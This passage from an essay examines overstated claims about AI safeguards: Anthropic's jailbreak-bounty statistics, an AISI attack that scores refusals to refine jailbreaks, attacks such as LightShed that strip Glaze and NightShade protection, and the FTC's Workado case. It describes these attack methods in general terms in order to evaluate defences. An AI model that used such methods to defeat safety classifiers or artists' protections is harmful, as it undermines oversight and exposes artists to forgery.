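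The 198,000 attempts are also individual queries rather than separate trials, and a tester may send thousands while developing a single jailbreak. An attacker's working time may be a better unit. The only universal jailbreak that testers found against an earlier one-stage version took 100 hours by the finder's estimate. If 100 hours of work counts as one trial, the 1,736 hours amount to about 17 trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.0015 per cent to roughly one in six. Neither figure is the true risk, but the second is closer to what a company would want to know about a determined attacker.

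The rule would have been misleading for another earlier version, a two-stage classifier. Participants in Anthropic's bounty sent it 569,000 queries without finding a jailbreak that got it to answer all the questions, which would put the upper limit at about 0.0005 per cent. According to a footnote in the paper, experts outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for the same system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The limit applied only to the bounty's participants, and these experts were a different group with different tools.

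Anthropic left this out of its public post about the later system, though it acknowledged that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. One more sentence about the experts would have made the post much harder to misread. In June, CNAS described the January result as the first time Anthropic's method had "achieved zero universal jailbreaks", although participants in the 2025 prototype's first bounty hadn't found one either.

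CNAS also explains why the result soon became outdated. In February 2026 the UK's AISI developed an automated attack that turns a model's refusals into a score. An attacker learns from an ordinary refusal only that the attempt failed, but can use the score to see whether the latest change brought the attack closer to succeeding. In April AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. This shows why a count of earlier failures is a poor guide to how an attacker will fare who can use every failure to improve the next attempt, though it does not contradict Anthropic's result, since GPT-5.5 is another company's model.

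### How Glaze describes its protection

The main description of Glaze on its website is unusually frank about the tool's limits. In July 2026, it included warnings that the changes Glaze makes to images are more visible on flat colours and smooth backgrounds, that a future algorithm may expose protected work, and that Glaze does little or nothing for styles that image generators have already learned, such as Van Gogh's. It omitted one limit that Shan and colleagues gave in their 2023 paper: a forger can ignore an established artist's protected pictures and train on work posted before Glaze existed.

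Higher up, the same page makes a much more confident claim. It lists seven things someone might do to a protected picture, including taking a screenshot, resizing it, compressing it, smoothing the pixels and adding noise, and then states: "None of those things break Glaze." Shan and colleagues provided evidence for part of this in 2023, when they tested pixel smoothing and found that the protection survived. But noisy upscaling adds noise to a picture and then enlarges it with an AI model. The sentence may be literally true if neither step breaks Glaze on its own, but an artist who reads it will not expect the combination to do so.

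The page also says that attackers will struggle unless they know exactly which "dimension" of the picture Glaze has altered. Noisy upscaling did not require this knowledge. The researchers used the same method on three tools, without having Glaze's code.

A more accurate version of the sentence about edits would be longer:

> In our 2023 tests, smoothing a picture's pixels did not remove Glaze's protection. In 2024, researchers removed much of the protection from version 1.1 by adding noise and then enlarging the picture with an AI model. Version 2.1 resists that method better in our own tests. We do not know how well it would resist someone who had studied it.

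The team could add to the first sentence any of the other edits for which it can cite results. The new wording is less reassuring, but an artist can use it to decide what to post.

The team also writes that it believes Glaze is the strongest tool against style mimicry. The 2024 tests give some reason to doubt this, because Mist spoiled more forgeries than Glaze when the forger didn't try to get around the protection. Hönig and colleagues thought that Glaze changed the pictures no more visibly than the other tools and sometimes less, so it may still offer the better trade-off between protection and visible change. The team could more easily defend a claim that Glaze is the strongest tool for how little it changes the picture.

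An artist cannot tell from a general claim how well a particular picture is protected. Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, found that the same protection method at the same strength works very differently from one artwork to another, even after allowing for chance differences between training runs. They also found that quick measurements can predict how well the protection will work before anyone trains a model. Their tool, PATINA, chooses the weakest setting that it predicts will be enough, and warns the artist if it predicts that no setting will work. Such a warning would be more useful to the picture's owner than an average result for thousands of pictures.

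### LightShed and the list of known attacks

In July 2026 the description still listed only IMPRESS and noisy upscaling as known attacks on Glaze. It omitted LightShed, which its developers had presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. The page may simply be out of date, since it called version 2.0 "the new update" in one place and mentioned version 2.1 in another. But an artist who sees a list of "currently" known attacks will assume it is up to date.

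Anyone can download the protection tools, so LightShed's developers could run ordinary pictures through them and compare the results with the originals. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) describes how the program learns from such examples to ignore a picture's content and reconstruct only the perturbation, which it then subtracts from the picture. This works because the perturbations have regular patterns. Glaze's developers stress on their website that its changes are different for each picture, but different changes can still have enough in common for a program to recognise them.

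Martin and colleagues examined pictures protected with Glaze and NightShade and found detectable patterns in every case they tested. Using one tool after the other made the patterns easier to detect, which artists who apply both for extra safety would probably want to know.

According to the summary of *LightShed*, the program correctly identified 99.98 per cent of pictures protected with NightShade and raised no false alarms on unprotected ones. *LightShed* also reports that the program is effective against Glaze and other tools, and that a single trained model can recognise several kinds of protection. But the summary gives figures only for NightShade, and it cites the 2023 Glaze paper without saying which version of Glaze was tested.

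The University of Cambridge's press release makes these results easy to misread. It describes critical weaknesses in both tools, which people had together downloaded almost nine million times, and later cites the 99.98 per cent figure for NightShade. That figure measures detection, but a hurried reader could conclude that LightShed removes 99.98 per cent of Glaze's protection. A company that used detection to leave protected pictures out of its training data would be doing what many of the artists want. To judge the danger from forgers, artists would need to know how often people accept a forgery made from cleaned pictures.

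The evidence on removal is mixed. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need* (Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an image generator learned from pictures of cats that had been protected with Mist and then cleaned with LightShed. In over 85 per cent of comparisons, participants preferred cats generated from unprotected pictures to those generated from the cleaned ones, and the paper concluded that LightShed had failed to remove Mist's protection. However, it found no significant difference between the results from unprotected pictures and from protected pictures that nobody had cleaned, so LightShed may itself have damaged the pictures. The comparison was also small, with 15 participants, and did not include Glaze.

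The front page of the Glaze website offered version 2.2 in November 2026, but the announcement mentioned only support for newer graphics cards. Neither that page nor the list of known attacks contains a reply to LightShed, so artists cannot learn from them whether the team has tested the current version against it. The team handled the two earlier attacks better by writing an analysis of each. Even a short entry stating that LightShed exists and that the team has not yet tested version 2.2 against it would help.

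### Attackers who claim too much

Researchers who break a defence can make the opposite mistake, treating the failure of one version as proof that no such defence works. TU Darmstadt's *LightShed Presented at USENIX Security ’25* (2025) describes Glaze, NightShade and similar tools as offering "only a false sense of protection". If artists believed that, they might abandon a tool that still stops casual forgers. One good attack is enough to support the more careful claim on LightShed's own project page, that the tools "cannot reliably prevent" AI models from training on protected pictures.

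The full title of the paper by Pleimling and colleagues refers to defeating image protection schemes in general, but they tested six, none of which involved Glaze. They asked ordinary image models to "denoise" protected pictures. The results are important because this method needs almost no skill, and it worked well in most tests. It was less successful against a watermark called Tree-Ring. The best model reduced the share of watermarked pictures that a detector recognised from 100 per cent to 68 per cent, so most of the watermarks could still be detected.

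Some of the other evidence is also weaker than the title suggests. In one test against Mist, the researchers used 19 pictures by Van Gogh and classified the style of the new images with CLIP. CLIP ranked his style in the top three for 74.6 per cent of the new images, but first for only 4.1 per cent. In its reply to IMPRESS, the Glaze team had objected to the use of famous painters and CLIP scores, and both objections apply here.

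Pleimling and colleagues went further than most by rebuilding two of the six schemes to try to withstand their attack. One rebuilt scheme protected only 17 per cent of a set of 17 pictures, and the other protected none. This is evidence that the problem is hard, although the schemes' own developers might have done better with more time. The researchers call such defences "challenging" to create and suggest a direction for future work, which is a fairer summary than their title.

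A claim about all defences of a kind needs either a broad sample or a general argument. Hönig and colleagues tested only three tools for a paper whose title makes such a claim, but they also argued that the forger always acts after the artist. That argument applies to any perturbation that an artist cannot change after posting. It supports the conclusion that artists can't rely on such tools for ever, but it doesn't show how long a particular version will last or how much effort a forger will need to defeat it.

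Researchers can avoid most of these problems by naming, in both the summary and the press release, the tools and versions they broke, and by stating separately why they expect others to fail. If they have not tested the newest version, they should say so in both places, because most artists will never read the paper.

### When an unsupported claim breaks the law

In the United States, companies can get into legal trouble for claiming more than they have tested. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought such a case in 2025 against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), Workado advertised an accuracy of over 98 per cent on all types of text from AI programs such as ChatGPT. The FTC alleged that the tool's model was trained to classify only academic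 writing, whereas customers mostly used it on marketing material. On non-academic AI-written text, it was right about 53 per cent of the time.

The FTC relied on section 5(a) of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. It alleged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado could not substantiate it at the time. A company can therefore break the law by making a claim it can't yet substantiate, even if the claim later turns out to be true. Under the settlement, any claims Workado makes about how well its detection products work must not be misleading, and Workado must have "competent and reliable evidence" for them that is sufficient in quantity, quality and timeliness.

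Those three requirements apply to a repaired defence. Five failed attempts to break it are too few to support a claim that it works. A test on the researchers' old examples is the wrong kind of evidence for a claim about new attacks, much as academic essays were the wrong kind of evidence for Workado's claim. A test of last year's version is out of date if the developer has changed the filter since.

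The order also requires Workado to keep its evidence and to post a description of it on the product's web page within a day of making a claim. Developers of defences should adopt this rule voluntarily. If they put a link to the test beside each claim, a specialist could see whether the claim that a defence "resists" attacks is based on ten examples or on months of adaptive attacks.

The FTC gave the order final approval by three votes to none, but it is a settlement, so no court tested the allegations, and it binds only Workado. *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model’s AI Detection Claims* (2025), a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, says that the standard of evidence for claims about AI performance is still developing and will probably require information about how a company trained and tested its model. The case also involved a commercial product, and it is less clear that the FTC would pursue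 a free university tool such as Glaze, though an artist who relies on a wrong claim loses just as much.

### What a correction should contain

When a claim turns out to be wrong, the developer should state what was wrong, which versions it affects and what users should do. The chatbot in this table is invented:

| Part of the correction | An image tool such as Glaze | A chatbot filter |
|---|---|---|
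| What was wrong | "We said that adding noise does not break Glaze. Adding noise and then enlarging the picture with an AI model can remove much of the protection." | "We said that our filter stops this jailbreak. We had tested only the prompts we were sent, and a reworded version gets through." |
| Which versions | "Version 1.1 is badly affected and version 2.0 less so. Version 2.1 did better in our own tests." | "The filter that ran from 3 to 21 March, in the app and in products built on our model." |
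| What to do | "Assume that forgers can use pictures you posted with the older versions. Treating them again will not protect copies that people have saved. Hold back new work that you would not post unprotected." | "If you only use the app, you need do nothing. If you run a product on our model, check your logs for those dates and keep your own filters on." |

The chatbot's developer gives dates because its users cannot look up a version number. A correction should also be dated, quote the original claim and stay on the page where the claim appeared. If the developer silently rewrites the sentence, people who have repeated it will not know that it changed. Researchers who overstated an attack owe the makers of the defence the same kind of correction. They should correct the paper and ask their university to correct the press release.

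Many users will never return to the page, so developers need to send them the correction another way. Workado had to email eligible customers about its settlement. Glaze's makers know less about their users because the desktop program sends them no art or personal data, but the program does check their servers periodically for updates. They could use that check to display the correction inside the program before an artist treats the next picture. They could also email their mailing list and contact artists who use the web version through their accounts.
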